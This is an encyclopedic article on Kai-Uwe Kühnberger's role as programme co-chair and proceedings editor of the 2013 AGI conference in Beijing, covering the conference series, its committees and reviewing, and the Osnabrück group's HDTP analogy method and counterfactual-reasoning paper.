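# Kai-Uwe Kühnberger and the Artificial General Intelligence conferences: the 2013 Beijing meeting and its proceedings

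## Background: the AGI conferences and Kühnberger's route to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI meant to handle the breadth of tasks that people can, including tasks its designers did not plan for. AGI researchers have held an annual conference since 2008, and the sixth, AGI-13, took place at Peking University in Beijing from 31 July to 3 August 2013. Kai-Uwe Kühnberger, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, was its programme co-chair. He also edited the proceedings with the logician Sebastian Rudolph and the computer scientist Pei Wang.

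### What the organisers meant by AGI

*Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang 2013), published in *AI Magazine* after the meeting, described AGI as the attempt to build systems that show intelligence "on a human level and scale" in realistic situations. According to the report, such a system must cope with environments it does not know in advance and tasks it was not specifically designed for, and its abilities must span the breadth of what people can do. A chess program meets none of these requirements, however well it plays, because its makers knew the board and the rules beforehand and it can do nothing else.

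The AGI community calls such programs narrow AI. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, defined narrow AI as the production of systems "displaying intelligence regarding specific, highly constrained tasks". The same phrase appeared four years later on the Beijing conference's home page, the AGI Society's *AGI-13 @ Beijing*.

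Both texts give a short history alongside the term. The organisers wrote that AI researchers originally wanted to build thinking machines, but the task proved too hard and most of them worked on narrow problems for some decades. Now, they wrote, more and more researchers recognise that a return to the original goal is both necessary and feasible. The account of the origins is fair, since the scientists who named the field in the 1950s did hope for machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The claim about a growing movement has less support. Goertzel and colleagues could point to 67 submissions in 2009, substantially more than the year before, but that is growth inside one small conference, and neither text gives figures for AI researchers at large. The organisers also used almost identical sentences about "recent years" in 2009 and 2013, so the passage is better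 read as a mission statement than as a report of a measured trend.

How far beyond human ability AGI should go was less settled. The 2009 editors wrote of "transhuman" intelligence, and the 2026 *Call for Papers* from the AGI Society, which runs the series, still refers to systems at the human level "and ultimately beyond". The definition that Kühnberger signed in 2013 stops at the human level. Some contributors doubted that the field had a shared definition. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2009) told the second conference that there was no consensus, although everyone expected to recognise AGI on sight, and that the candidates ranged from exact simulations of a human brain to infinitely capable systems. In September 2026, leading figures at OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA suggested that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. The society then compared the model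 with a long list of proposed tests, and its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concluded that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

The organisers of the Beijing meeting invited work "based on different understandings of intelligence" on their home page, so helping to run the conference did not commit anyone to a particular theory of intelligence.

### How the series began and who runs it

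A workshop in Washington, DC, in May 2006 preceded the AGI conferences. The first conference was held at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, followed by meetings in Arlington, Lugano, Mountain View and Oxford before the one in Beijing, according to the page *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* on dblp, the main online bibliography for computer science. Wang edited the Memphis proceedings with Ben Goertzel, then at the company Novamente, and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis.

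The AGI Conference's contents list, *AGI-08 Papers*, has 32 full-length papers and nine position statements on varied subjects. John Laird wrote about extending Soar, one of the oldest cognitive architectures (general designs for how memory, learning, reasoning and action fit together in a mind-like system). Ronald Arkin wrote about building ethical limits into robots that can kill. A workshop after the main programme included Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which later became a standard reference in the literature on AI risk.

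The AGI Society, a nonprofit organisation, runs the conferences in cooperation with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main US-based association of AI researchers. Kühnberger and colleagues date that cooperation to the first meeting in 2008. It linked the young series to the established field, though an association that cooperates in this way does not usually choose the papers or vouch for them. Goertzel is the longest-standing leader of the series. His curriculum vitae, Goertzel (2021), lists founding and steering the conferences and chairing the society.

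The conference series continues. According to the publisher, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the proceedings of the Reykjavik meeting, contains 72 full papers from 179 submissions. The San Francisco volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* by Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2026), contains 60 from 167. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* gives annual attendance as more than 500, including people online.

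### Kühnberger's training and research

Kühnberger took a doctorate in computational linguistics at the University of Tübingen under Uwe Mönnich, but the thesis, *Formal Frameworks for Circular Phenomena* (Kühnberger, 2001), is mostly logic. It studies expressions that lead back to themselves. The best known is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

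The thesis compares several ways of handling such circles. The philosopher Saul Kripke's method starts with no sentences labelled true or false and adds labels in stages until a further stage changes nothing. The liar sentence never gets a label, and the rest of the language keeps its ordinary truths and falsehoods. Revision theories allow the label to change from stage to stage and study the pattern of changes. In the last part of the thesis, Kühnberger turned to set theory and used circular structures to model truth and the difference between private and common knowledge. Common knowledge is itself circular, since everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

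Sources give different years for the doctorate. The biography in the AGI-13 report and the German National Library's entry for the thesis, *Formal frameworks for circular phenomena*, both give 2002. According to Tübingen's own record, the faculty accepted the thesis on 20 July 2001 and the university put the text online on 22 March 2002. German universities generally require publication before they confer the title, which probably explains why the biography has the later year.

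By 2004 Kühnberger was publishing with Helmar Gust, a long-term co-author in the research group at Osnabrück's Institute of Cognitive Science. Many of the titles in dblp's *Kai-Uwe Kühnberger* concern analogy, the use of a familiar subject to make sense of an unfamiliar one, as when a teacher compares electric current to water in a pipe. The group had its own logic-based method for finding analogies, Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection (HDTP).

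A second line of work was neural-symbolic integration, which combines neural networks with logical or symbolic reasoning. The two are hard to combine because a network takes in fixed-length lists of numbers, whereas logical formulas can nest to any depth and contain variables that can stand for anything. In a 2004 paper, Gust and Kühnberger dealt with this by rewriting the logic in a form without variables and training the network on that.

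Non-classical reasoning covers inference that departs from the rules of standard logic. In standard logic, a proved conclusion stays proved whatever else one learns, and a single contradiction lets one derive any statement. People do not reason like that, and a program that collects knowledge from many texts needs to avoid doing so, since the texts will contradict each other. Several of Kühnberger's papers from 2006 and 2007, written with Ekaterina Ovchinnikova, deal with the practical problem of automatically extending an ontology (a structured vocabulary of concepts for use by a computer) and repairing the inconsistencies that result.

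By the time of the Beijing meeting, Kühnberger was a professor and dean of Osnabrück's faculty of human sciences. The biography in the AGI-13 report also lists him as editor-in-chief of the Springer book series Thinking Machines and survey editor of the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*, so AGI-13 had recruited a senior academic with a good deal of editing experience. He stayed at the same institute and later took part in the research training group "Computational Cognition", which is listed in the German Research Foundation (DFG) entry *Professor Dr. Kai-Uwe Kühnberger*. Many of his papers since 2023 have dealt with language models. The title of a 2023 paper on how such models perform outside language includes the phrase "a Step Closer to General AI".

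### The path into the series

On 10 September 2007 Osnabrück hosted a one-day workshop on the foundations of AI, attached to that year's German AI conference. Its organisers were Pascal Hitzler and Sebastian Rudolph, both then at Karlsruhe, and Thomas Roth-Berghofer of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. In the announcement, ILLC's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, they acknowledged that applications drive most AI research, but listed the quest for intelligent behaviour "as envisioned in the early days of AI research" among the foundational questions. The AGI organisers were writing similar things at the time, but they also complained about narrow AI.

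Hitzler, Roth-Berghofer and Rudolph (2007) published five papers from the workshop in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. The first, by Kühnberger and six colleagues, was "Modeling Human-Level Intelligence by Integrated Cognition in a Hybrid Architecture". A hybrid architecture combines different kinds of components, typically symbolic and neural, in one system. The group was well placed to try this because its members were publishing separately that year on analogy, ontology repair and networks that learn logical theories.

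Six months later the same seven authors published a full paper in the proceedings of the Memphis conference, on learning from inconsistencies in an integrated cognitive architecture. Four members of the group also published a five-page position statement there. *Analogy as Integrating Framework for Human-Level Reasoning* (Schwering, Krumnack and colleagues, 2008) proposed that analogy could unite the different kinds of reasoning.

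The dblp bibliography lists seven papers by Kühnberger at AGI conferences, but it omits those from 2009 and 2010. The tables of contents of the *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) and the *Proceedings of the 3d Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2010) list three more.

| Conference | Paper | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, Memphis | Learning from Inconsistencies in an Integrated Cognitive Architecture | Geibel, Gust, Krumnack, Ovchinnikova, Schwering, Wandmacher |
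| 2008, Memphis | Analogy as Integrating Framework for Human-Level Reasoning | Schwering, Krumnack, Gust |
| 2009, Arlington | The Role of Logic in AGI Systems | Gust, Krumnack, Schwering |
| 2009, Arlington | The Importance of Being Neural-Symbolic | Hitzler |
| 2010, Lugano | Remarks on the Meaning of Analogical Relations | Krumnack, Gust, Schwering |
| 2011, Mountain View | Rationality and General Intelligence | Gust, Krumnack, Martínez, Abdel-Fattah, Schmidt |
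| 2012, Oxford | Creativity, Cognitive Mechanisms, and Logic | Abdel-Fattah, Besold |
| 2013, Beijing | Utilizing Cognitive Mechanisms in the Analysis of Counterfactual Conditionals by AGI Systems | Abdel-Fattah, Krumnack |
| 2015, Berlin | Anchoring Knowledge in Interaction | Besold, d'Avila Garcez, Saffiotti, Fischer, Bundy |
| 2016, New York | Towards a Computational Framework for Function-Driven Concept Invention | Potyka, Gómez-Ramírez |

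Kühnberger therefore had at least one paper at each of the first six conferences, and seven papers in total before Beijing. Hitzler, his co-author on one of the 2009 papers, had organised the Osnabrück workshop with Rudolph and was an editor of the 2009 proceedings. Hitzler and Kühnberger also wrote a short article that year, "Facets of Artificial General Intelligence", for the German AI journal *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

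Kühnberger also chaired a two-hour session on adaptive agents in Lugano, according to the programme in the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release*. The session had five papers and three position statements, none of them from Osnabrück. A session chair introduces the speakers, keeps them to time (in Lugano, 15 minutes for a paper and three for a position statement) and leads the discussion. Conferences tend to give this small job to people the organisers already know.

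The AGI-13 report does not explain how the chairs were chosen. Kühnberger's five years of papers and old connection with Rudolph make his selection unsurprising, but they don't prove how he came to the post in Beijing.

### What programme chairs and editors decide

The programme chairs of a computer-science conference run the reviewing. They normally write the call for papers, which sets the topics and the deadline, and recruit a programme committee of researchers. Several committee members review each submission. The chairs read the reviews, settle disagreements between reviewers, make the final decision on each paper, and arrange the accepted papers into sessions. The conference chair, who at AGI-13 was Wang, is responsible for the whole event.

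These decisions matter. In 2009 the second conference accepted 33 of its 67 submissions (49%) as full papers and another 13 as position papers. Chairs who cared more about formal rigour or working software, for example, could have chosen a noticeably different programme from the same submissions. But chairs can only choose from what people send them, and they rely heavily on reviewers' scores. They also commonly accept competent papers whose theses they think are wrong. Serving as chair is good evidence that colleagues trusted a person's judgement and that the person thought the conference worth months of unpaid work, but it is poor evidence of the person's views on questions such as when AGI will arrive.

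In computer science, the programme chairs usually edit the proceedings, and this work mostly follows from the reviewing. The editors collect the final versions, put them in order, write a preface and send everything to the publisher. For Lugano, for example, the AGI Conference's *Call For Papers* allowed six pages for a full paper and two for a position paper, and the organisers warned that they would leave out anything late or wrongly formatted. Editors are responsible for the selection, but responsibility for a paper's claims stays with its authors.

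The team editing the AGI proceedings has changed over the years. dblp lists the editors for thirteen of the conferences from 2008 to 2022, and Goertzel is among them in every year except 2011 and 2013. Kühnberger is listed once, for the Beijing conference.

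## What committee lists, calls and programmes show about the role

The AGI Conference's *Committees* page for AGI-13 in Beijing lists Kühnberger as one of the twelve members of the organising committee and, with Sebastian Rudolph, as co-chair of the programme committee. On the opening morning he ran a workshop with Ahmed Abdel-Fattah, a colleague from Osnabrück. Two days later he chaired the session on theoretical and conceptual issues, according to the AGI Conference's *Schedule*. Three of the five talks in that session had Osnabrück authors, whereas the session he had chaired in Lugano three years earlier had none. After the meeting he wrote the report for *AI Magazine* with Rudolph and Pei Wang.

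Wang chaired the conference. The series also has a steering committee, which at AGI-13 consisted of Ben Goertzel as chair and Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the Australian National University. The same two men made up the committee in 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2016. Such committees usually choose where future conferences are held and who chairs them. Kühnberger had a large say over one year's papers, but in those years he was not on the committee that directs the series.

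### The call, the deadline and the reviewing

Goertzel and Wang (2012) signed and sent out *AGI 2013*, a preliminary call for papers for the Beijing meeting, about two months before the Oxford conference of December 2012. Kühnberger and Rudolph did not sign it, but it already named them as programme chairs. The other members of the programme committee were still "to be announced later".

The call listed 22 topics, including agent architectures, robotics, creativity, the philosophy of AI and the effects of AGI on society. The one firm condition was that each paper should contribute specifically to the development of AGI. Authors could submit a full paper of up to 10 pages with original research, or a technical communication of up to 4 pages. Technical communications were for position papers, preliminary results and summaries of work they had recently published elsewhere.

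The original submission deadline was 1 March 2013, and the chairs were to announce their decisions on 20 April. Wang and Goertzel warned authors not to expect an extension in a reminder on the Logic List, *AGI 2013*, and told anyone with a special reason for delay to ask the programme co-chairs in advance. On 9 March, however, Rudolph (2013) announced an extension in *New Deadline March 22nd*, although the message itself gave the new date as 24 March. Decisions moved to 30 April, but final versions were still due on 15 May. This cut the time for reviewing from 50 days to 37 and the time for revisions from 25 days to 15.

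Computer science conferences routinely extend their submission deadlines, usually because the chairs want more papers. The chairs of AGI-13 had reason to want more, since the Oxford meeting had ended less than twelve weeks before the original deadline and many regular contributors had just used up their material.

In their preface to the Beijing proceedings, Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang put the acceptance rate at approximately 47%. They did not give the number of submissions or the number of reviews per paper. The volume has 20 papers from the main conference and three from a special session on robotics, which had its own submission procedure. The rate implies about 43 submissions if it covers only the main conference papers, and about 49 if it covers all 23.

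Either figure is low for the series. Mountain View had 103 submissions in 2011 and Oxford had 80 in 2012, according to their proceedings. The three meetings after Beijing had between 65 and 72. AGI-13 probably had the smallest pool of the six conferences from 2011 to 2016, so its chairs had less room to shape the programme than their title suggests. Its acceptance rate was also higher than Oxford's 42.5%. The submissions may have been better or the chairs more lenient, but a conference with a fixed number of slots tends to accept a larger share of a small pool regardless.

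The editors also wrote that they had based their decisions "exclusively" on scientific quality. This assurance, common in prefaces, would be more convincing if they had explained how they handled submissions from Osnabrück, since the volume includes a paper by Kühnberger and several by members of his institute. Conferences normally keep chairs out of decisions on their own papers, and AGI-13 may well have done the same.

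Springer published the electronic version on 24 June and the printed book on 18 July, so the proceedings were out before the conference began.

### Who reviewed the papers

The programme committee list on the conference website has 51 names, including the two co-chairs. Twelve members worked at German institutions, four of them at Osnabrück: Kühnberger, Tarek Besold, Helmar Gust and Frank Jäkel. Only five worked at companies. Three of those were at very small ones (Goertzel and Nil Geisweiller at Novamente, and Eric Baum at Baum Research Enterprises), and the other two were Randal Koene of Halcyon Molecular and Moshe Looks of Google. The printed list omits Rafal Rzepka of Hokkaido University and gives Simone Paolo Ponzetto's affiliation as Mannheim instead of Rome, which makes 13 German affiliations out of 50.

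Germany's share was unusually high that year. The table gives the same counts for the conferences from 2010 to 2016. The lists for 2010, 2013 and 2014 come from the conference website, and the rest come from the proceedings.

| Conference | Names on programme committee | At Osnabrück | At German institutions (including Osnabrück) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Lugano | 31 | 1 | 4 (13%) |
| 2011, Mountain View | 61 | 1 | 6 (10%) |
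| 2012, Oxford | 37 | 1 | 4 (11%) |
| 2013, Beijing | 51 | 4 | 12 (24%) |
| 2014, Quebec City | 54 | 3 | 9 (17%) |
| 2015, Berlin | 41 | 3 | 5 (12%) |
| 2016, New York | 52 | 1 | 5 (10%) |

Twenty-nine of the 51 committee members had not served on any of the three previous programme committees, and these newcomers included many specialists in logic and formal knowledge representation. Markus Krötzsch and Stefan Woltran work on logic in computer science. Sergei Kuznetsov, Sergei Obiedkov and Amedeo Napoli are known for formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for deriving a hierarchy of concepts from a table of objects and their properties. Boicho Kokinov and Bipin Indurkhya had worked for years on models of analogy and metaphor, a subject close to Kühnberger's own.

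Six of the 49 ordinary members had already written an AGI conference paper with Kühnberger: Besold, Gust, Pascal Hitzler, Maricarmen Martínez, Ekaterina Ovchinnikova and Angela Schwering. All three organisers of the 2007 workshop in Osnabrück were also involved, Rudolph as co-chair and Hitzler and Thomas Roth-Berghofer as members.

Only six members of the 2010 Lugano committee were on the Beijing committee, and two of those were the co-chairs. The 2010 committee included leading machine learning theorists such as Leslie Valiant, Robert Schapire and Richard Sutton, none of whom reviewed for AGI-13. Valiant and Schapire were already missing from the 2011 and 2012 lists, when other people chaired the programme, so Kühnberger and Rudolph can't have caused their departure. Sutton was also missing in 2011 but served again in 2012. The new chairs may not have asked him for Beijing, or he may have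 declined.

According to the AGI Conference's 2014 list, 33 of the 51 members stayed on for Quebec City. About half of the 29 newcomers had left, including Krötzsch, Woltran, Kuznetsov, Obiedkov and Kokinov. Laurent Orseau, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, was one of the new programme chairs, and several researchers in that field joined the committee, including Tor Lattimore, Peter Sunehag and Joel Veness. The committees seem to have leaned towards the programme chairs' interests, which in 2013 were logic, ontologies and analogy.

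This pattern across lists does not establish who invited any particular reviewer. Kühnberger and Rudolph had overlapping networks. Hitzler, for example, had written papers with both, and he and Krötzsch had written a textbook with Rudolph. Rudolph also sent the notice of the new deadline to a mailing list for description logic, the family of logics behind most formal ontologies, so some of the logicians may have come through him. Wang and Goertzel could suggest names too. The lists also leave out everyone who declined, so a committee with many friends of the chairs may only mean that friends accept more often.

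### Beijing, next to the main AI conference

AGI-13 was the first conference in the series held in Asia. It ended just before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's largest general meetings, opened in Beijing. Goertzel and Wang advertised the chance to attend both on one trip. They hoped to attract a mixture of AGI regulars, IJCAI speakers and Asian researchers who had had little contact with the Western AGI community. Kühnberger and colleagues later said that promoting AGI research in Asia was a major reason for choosing Beijing. Wang had studied at Peking University in the 1980s, which may have helped with practical arrangements, though none of the organisers mentioned it as a reason.

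According to the AGI Conference's *Sponsors* page, two centres at the university hosted the meeting, one for speech and hearing in the department of machine intelligence and one for logic, language and cognition in the philosophy department. An evening session on AGI in Asia had two speakers from Beijing, one from Xiamen and one from Novosibirsk.

Researchers based in Asia had a visible part in the Beijing meeting but very little in selecting its papers. Only two of the 51 programme committee members worked at Asian institutions, Indurkhya in Hyderabad and Rzepka in Sapporo, and none worked in China. Two years earlier, the committee for the California meeting had included three researchers from Chinese institutions. One of them, Zhongzhi Shi, served on the organising committee for Beijing and gave talks there, but did not review papers.

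All the talks took place in a single track, so everyone could hear them all. This is unusual for an AI conference, but Kühnberger and colleagues argued that it suited the AGI community because it exposed people to methods outside their own training. It was also easy to arrange, since the main conference had only 20 papers in four 90-minute sessions.

In the preface, dated May 2013, the editors praised the "exciting presentations" of four keynote speakers more than two months before anyone had spoken. Only three of the four appear in the final schedule. The missing speaker was Sam Adams of IBM. The other three had quite different ideas of what AGI research should look like:

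- Stuart Shapiro, of the University at Buffalo, presented MGLAIR, an architecture that links logical reasoning to a lower layer for perception and movement. He illustrated it with agents that included cleaning and delivery robots.
- Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon State University, talked about CALO, an electronic secretary that combined email management, scheduling, meeting summaries and other office tasks.
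- Dileep George, of the company Vicarious, wanted to build AGI "the brain way". He proposed starting with perception and action, using the hierarchical structure of the neocortex as a model, and leaving reasoning and planning for later.

Dietterich was also president-elect of AAAI, so his presence linked the small conference to the mainstream of the field. CALO is a borderline case under the organisers' definition of AGI, because its builders had chosen the tasks in advance. Kühnberger and colleagues considered it relevant because it integrated so many abilities in one system.

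On the last day, Shapiro gave a three-hour tutorial on building an MGLAIR agent, and Hutter gave one of the same length on his AIXI model, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run exactly.

The *AI Magazine* report is useful for such details, but its three authors were describing their own event. They called it "a great success" and gave no attendance figure. They did report that submissions came from 23 countries, a wide spread for fewer than about 50 papers.

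### What "Formal MAGIC" was for

The workshop, "Formalizing Mechanisms for Artificial General Intelligence and Cognition", was the closest of Kühnberger's activities in Beijing to his own research. In the call for papers, the Logic List's *FormalMAGiC*, the organisers argued that psychologists may consider a mental process well understood even though nobody has described it precisely enough for a programmer to implement. They wanted researchers to supply those descriptions, using logic, symbols or probabilities.

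Most people, for example, can see the analogy between an atom and a solar system, but a program needs explicit rules for deciding that the nucleus corresponds to the sun, that orbiting carries over and that heat does not. The call also named imagining alternatives to reality, abstraction, and conceptual blending, which combines two familiar ideas into a new one, as "houseboat" combines "house" and "boat". The Osnabrück group was publishing on all these subjects at the time.

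Papers could be up to five pages long, and accepted ones were to appear online in a series run by Kühnberger's institute. The AGI Conference's *Workshops* page lists seven accepted contributions. One of them, "Formal Magic for Analogies", was by Ulf Krumnack, Abdel-Fattah and Kühnberger, but it is missing from the timetable on the same page and from the conference schedule, so the organisers apparently did not present their own paper. The morning had invited lectures by Shi and Shapiro and a broader range of talks than the call might suggest. Kristinn Thórisson, for example, spoke about the harm that oversimplification in computer science does to AI research. Formal models have to leave things out, so this was an awkward subject for the workshop, and its inclusion suggests that the organisers did not select only talks they agreed with.

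Matthew Iklé and Orseau organized the afternoon workshop, "Probability Theory or Not?", which addressed a current dispute in the AGI community over whether an intelligent system should represent uncertainty with standard probabilities. Goertzel argued that probability theory follows from fairly weak assumptions about consistency. Wang, whose reasoning system measures uncertainty differently, discussed the problems of applying it.

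### Service before and after Beijing

Kühnberger was a member of the programme committee from 2010 to 2012, co-chair in 2013, and a member again from 2014 to 2016. An ordinary member's workload is light. According to the Quebec City proceedings, each submission in 2014 had an average of 2.7 reviews, so a member of that 54-person committee would have written about three.

In 2016 Kühnberger had a second role as one of five people, including Wang and Thórisson, responsible for the doctoral consortium, according to the AGI Conference page for the event. At a doctoral consortium, PhD students present unfinished work to senior researchers and get advice on it. That year's AGI conference, in New York, was part of a joint event on human-level intelligence, together with meetings on biologically inspired architectures, neural-symbolic reasoning, and AI and cognition. Besold, who had by then moved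 from Osnabrück to Bolzano, was general chair of the joint event.

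## What the AGI-13 proceedings contain

The Beijing proceedings are volume 7999 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, in the sub-series on artificial intelligence. They contain 23 papers over 207 pages: 17 full papers, three technical communications and three papers from the special session on cognitive robotics. Kühnberger's paper comes first only because the editors arranged each group alphabetically by first author, in this case Ahmed Abdel-Fattah.

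The table sorts the papers by main subject.

| Approach | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 7 | Mathematical theories of induction, learning programs, curiosity, combining neural perception with logic |
| Cognitive architectures | 4 | Two-player games, fast and slow thinking, decisions in real-world settings, the body's role in thought |
| Language and programming | 4 | An artificial language for talking to AGIs, natural language, programming methods |
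| Robotics | 3 | Talking robots, learning skills, theories of cognition |
| General theory and method | 3 | Tractability, model construction, AI as a science |
| Logic and analogy | 2 | Counterfactuals, the difficulty of computing analogies |

A few papers could be grouped differently. According to the AGI Conference schedule, the organisers put two of the learning papers and one of the analogy papers in a session on architectures, and Kühnberger's paper in a session on programming and natural language.

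Goertzel's paper on Lojban++ contains one of the more unusual proposals. Lojban is an invented language with a grammar based on logic and a few hundred speakers. Goertzel wanted to add English vocabulary to it and use the result to teach early AGI systems. He reasoned that a machine needs common sense to understand ordinary language, but the easiest way to acquire common sense is to read. A language with almost no ambiguity might let a machine get started. The paper proposes software for this but does not report a test. Developers later got around the problem by training large language models on huge amounts of ordinary text.

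### Who wrote the papers

dblp lists 48 authors for the proceedings, 40 of whom appear only once. Goertzel is an author of four papers. Tarek Besold of Osnabrück has three, as do Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel of Reykjavik University, who wrote all three together.

Osnabrück has five papers in total. One is Kühnberger's, three are Besold's (two of them with Robert Robere of the University of Toronto), and one is by Abdel-Fattah and three co-authors. The Osnabrück, Goertzel and Thórisson groups share no papers and together produced 12 of the 20 main conference papers. All three technical communications came from Besold or Goertzel.

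Fourteen of those 20 papers have at least one author who served on the programme committee or, in Wang's case, chaired the conference. This is common in a small field, where most people qualified to review also submit papers. The volume therefore represents a fairly settled group of researchers and is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general thought of AGI.

### How HDTP finds an analogy

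Two of the Osnabrück papers depend on HDTP, the group's method for finding analogies. HDTP starts with two lists of logical statements, a source list about a familiar subject and a target list about a less familiar one. It finds what the lists have in common, then uses the rest of the source to make guesses about the target.

A standard example compares an atom to the solar system. *FAME* (2023), on another program for finding analogies, includes a formal list of the relevant facts. A shortened version is enough to show the method:

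| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| mass(sun) > mass(planet) | mass(nucleus) > mass(electron) | mass(X) > mass(Y) |
| attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) | attracts(X, Y) |
| revolves-around(planet, sun) | no matching statement | |

The third column is the result of anti-unification. The program compares two statements, keeps what they share, and puts a variable wherever they differ. It looks for the most specific pattern that fits both. A single variable Z would also fit both statements about attraction, but it would not show that they are about attraction.

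Replacing X with "sun" and Y with "planet" in the pattern gives the source statements, and replacing X with "nucleus" and Y with "electron" gives the target statements. Together, these substitutions form the analogy, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. The same substitutions work in both of the first two rows. HDTP favors such reuse because a correspondence that holds across several statements is less likely to be a coincidence. The differences between planets and electrons don't matter because, as *Structure Transfer* (2025) explains, this approach to analogy depends on the relations between objects, not on the objects themselves.

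The last step is transfer. The statement that the planet revolves around the sun has no match among the statements about the atom, so the program uses the substitutions to translate it into "the electron revolves around the nucleus". Schmidt, Krumnack and colleagues (2014), in *Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection*, call the results of this step hypotheses. The caution is justified, because physicists gave up the idea that electrons follow planet-like orbits. The same step would also carry over the sun's heat if the source list mentioned it, so something other than the substitutions has to separate good guesses from bad ones.

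Most comparisons are harder than this one, because the two lists rarely use the same words. *Restricted Higher-Order Anti-Unification for Analogy Making* (2007), by Krumnack, Schwering and colleagues, compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat passing along a bar from a cup of coffee to a metal cube. The water stands higher in the beaker than in the vial, and the coffee is hotter than the cube. To match these facts, the program needs a variable T that can stand for a function, height in one case and temperature in the other. The shared pattern is then T(A) > T(B).

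Simple anti-unification has no such variables. If one allows them without limits, however, there can be an endless series of ever more general patterns. Krumnack and colleagues therefore allowed only four operations for getting from a pattern to a statement, and gave each a cost:

- Renaming a variable is free.
- Replacing a variable with a specific symbol costs 1.
- Changing the order of a term's arguments costs 1.
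- Inserting a new variable into a term costs 1, plus 1 for each argument the new variable takes.

They proved that any two terms then have only finitely many shared patterns, not counting those that differ only in variable names. The program picks the pattern with the lowest total cost. For example, the pattern "connected(A, B, C)" costs 3 to turn into the beaker, vial and pipe, and 7 to turn into the coffee in its cup, the cube and the bar. The second cost is higher because the program has to build "the coffee in the cup" from the single variable A.

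The analogy with the water also suggests a new idea, that something nobody can see, namely heat, moves along the bar. The group thought such reasoning might explain a good deal of human learning. Gust and Kühnberger's *Explaining Effective Learning by Analogical Reasoning* proposed HDTP as an account of how people learn from far fewer examples than machine learning algorithms need.

Some specialists still think well of HDTP. *Types of Relations* (2025), which models analogy with a different kind of mathematics, describes it as particularly well developed among logic-based approaches.

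### Caesar in the Korean War

Kühnberger's paper in the volume, *Utilizing Cognitive Mechanisms in the Analysis of Counterfactual Conditionals by AGI Systems*, applies this machinery to counterfactual conditionals, statements about what would have happened if something false had been true. Standard logic helps little with these, because it counts every "if" statement with a false first half as true. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker judged counterfactuals by the possible worlds most similar to the real one. Kühnberger and his co-authors, Abdel-Fattah and Krumnack, objected that Lewis left "similar" unclear. They proposed that a machine should build the imaginary world explicitly and then check whether the conclusion holds in it.

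Their main example is an old one from philosophy. If Julius Caesar had been in command during the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or the catapult? They described each war in three statements:

- **Gallic Wars:** Caesar commands the Roman army in the Gallic Wars. The catapult is considered the most devastating weapon. Caesar uses the most devastating weapon.
- **Korean War:** MacArthur commands the American army in the Korean War. The atom bomb is considered the most devastating weapon. MacArthur does not use the atom bomb.

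Anti-unification matches the statements about command and about weapons, pairing Caesar with MacArthur, the Roman army with the American, the Gallic Wars with the Korean War, and the catapult with the atom bomb. The machine then mixes the two descriptions into an imaginary world, or blend, under four rules. The "if" part of the sentence must be true in the blend. The machine must use the same member of each pair throughout. The blend must not contain contradictions, and it should keep as many of the original statements as possible.

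The "if" part puts Caesar in command of the American army in Korea, which settles every pair except the weapons. In one blend, Caesar uses the atom bomb because it is the most devastating weapon. The machine has to drop MacArthur's restraint, since applying it to Caesar would cause a contradiction. In the other blend, Caesar uses the catapult. Abdel-Fattah and colleagues were happy to have two answers because people also disagree about such sentences, but the catapult blend ranked higher under their fourth rule.

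That ranking is doubtful, because the catapult blend breaks their second rule. It describes both the atom bomb and the catapult as the most devastating weapon, but the machine is supposed to choose one. If it chose the catapult consistently, MacArthur's refusal to use the bomb would become Caesar's refusal to use the catapult, and the machine would have to drop that statement to avoid a contradiction. Both blends would then keep three statements and rank equally.

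The paper also leaves the method largely untested. Its authors wrote the example in simplified English, chose the six facts by hand and did not report running a program on it. The result depends heavily on the choice of facts, since the catapult blend fails if one adds the statement that the American army has no catapults. The authors also did not compare the results with people's judgements, and they acknowledged that computational models still needed investigation. Lee and Barnden, at the University of Birmingham, had already used a reasoning program to check certain counterfactuals in 2001.

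Abdel-Fattah and colleagues suggested counterfactuals as a benchmark for comparing AGI systems. They recognised that this would require a common way of representing knowledge, which the field did not have.

### Why HDTP is hard to compute

The example about Caesar has six statements, and a realistic one might have thousands. In *When Almost Is Not Even Close*, Besold and Robere (2013) studied how HDTP performs as its inputs grow. People find analogies with limited time and memory, so a method that needs an astronomical number of steps is unlikely to describe how they do it. Besold and Robere turned this into a requirement for AGI research, the "Tractable AGI thesis", which says that a model of a mental ability may be slow in general but must be reasonably fast whenever certain quantities that are small in practice stay small.

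HDTP can also derive new statements from its inputs before matching them. No algorithm can settle in every case whether one statement of this kind of logic follows from others, so Besold and Robere set that part aside and analysed only the matching. The results depend on which operations the program may use:

- With only renaming and replacement by specific symbols, an efficient algorithm exists.
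- When the program may also reorder arguments, the problem becomes NP-complete. No efficient algorithm is known for any problem of this type, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A single permitted reordering is enough to make the matching hard.
- Allowing insertions as well does not make it any easier.

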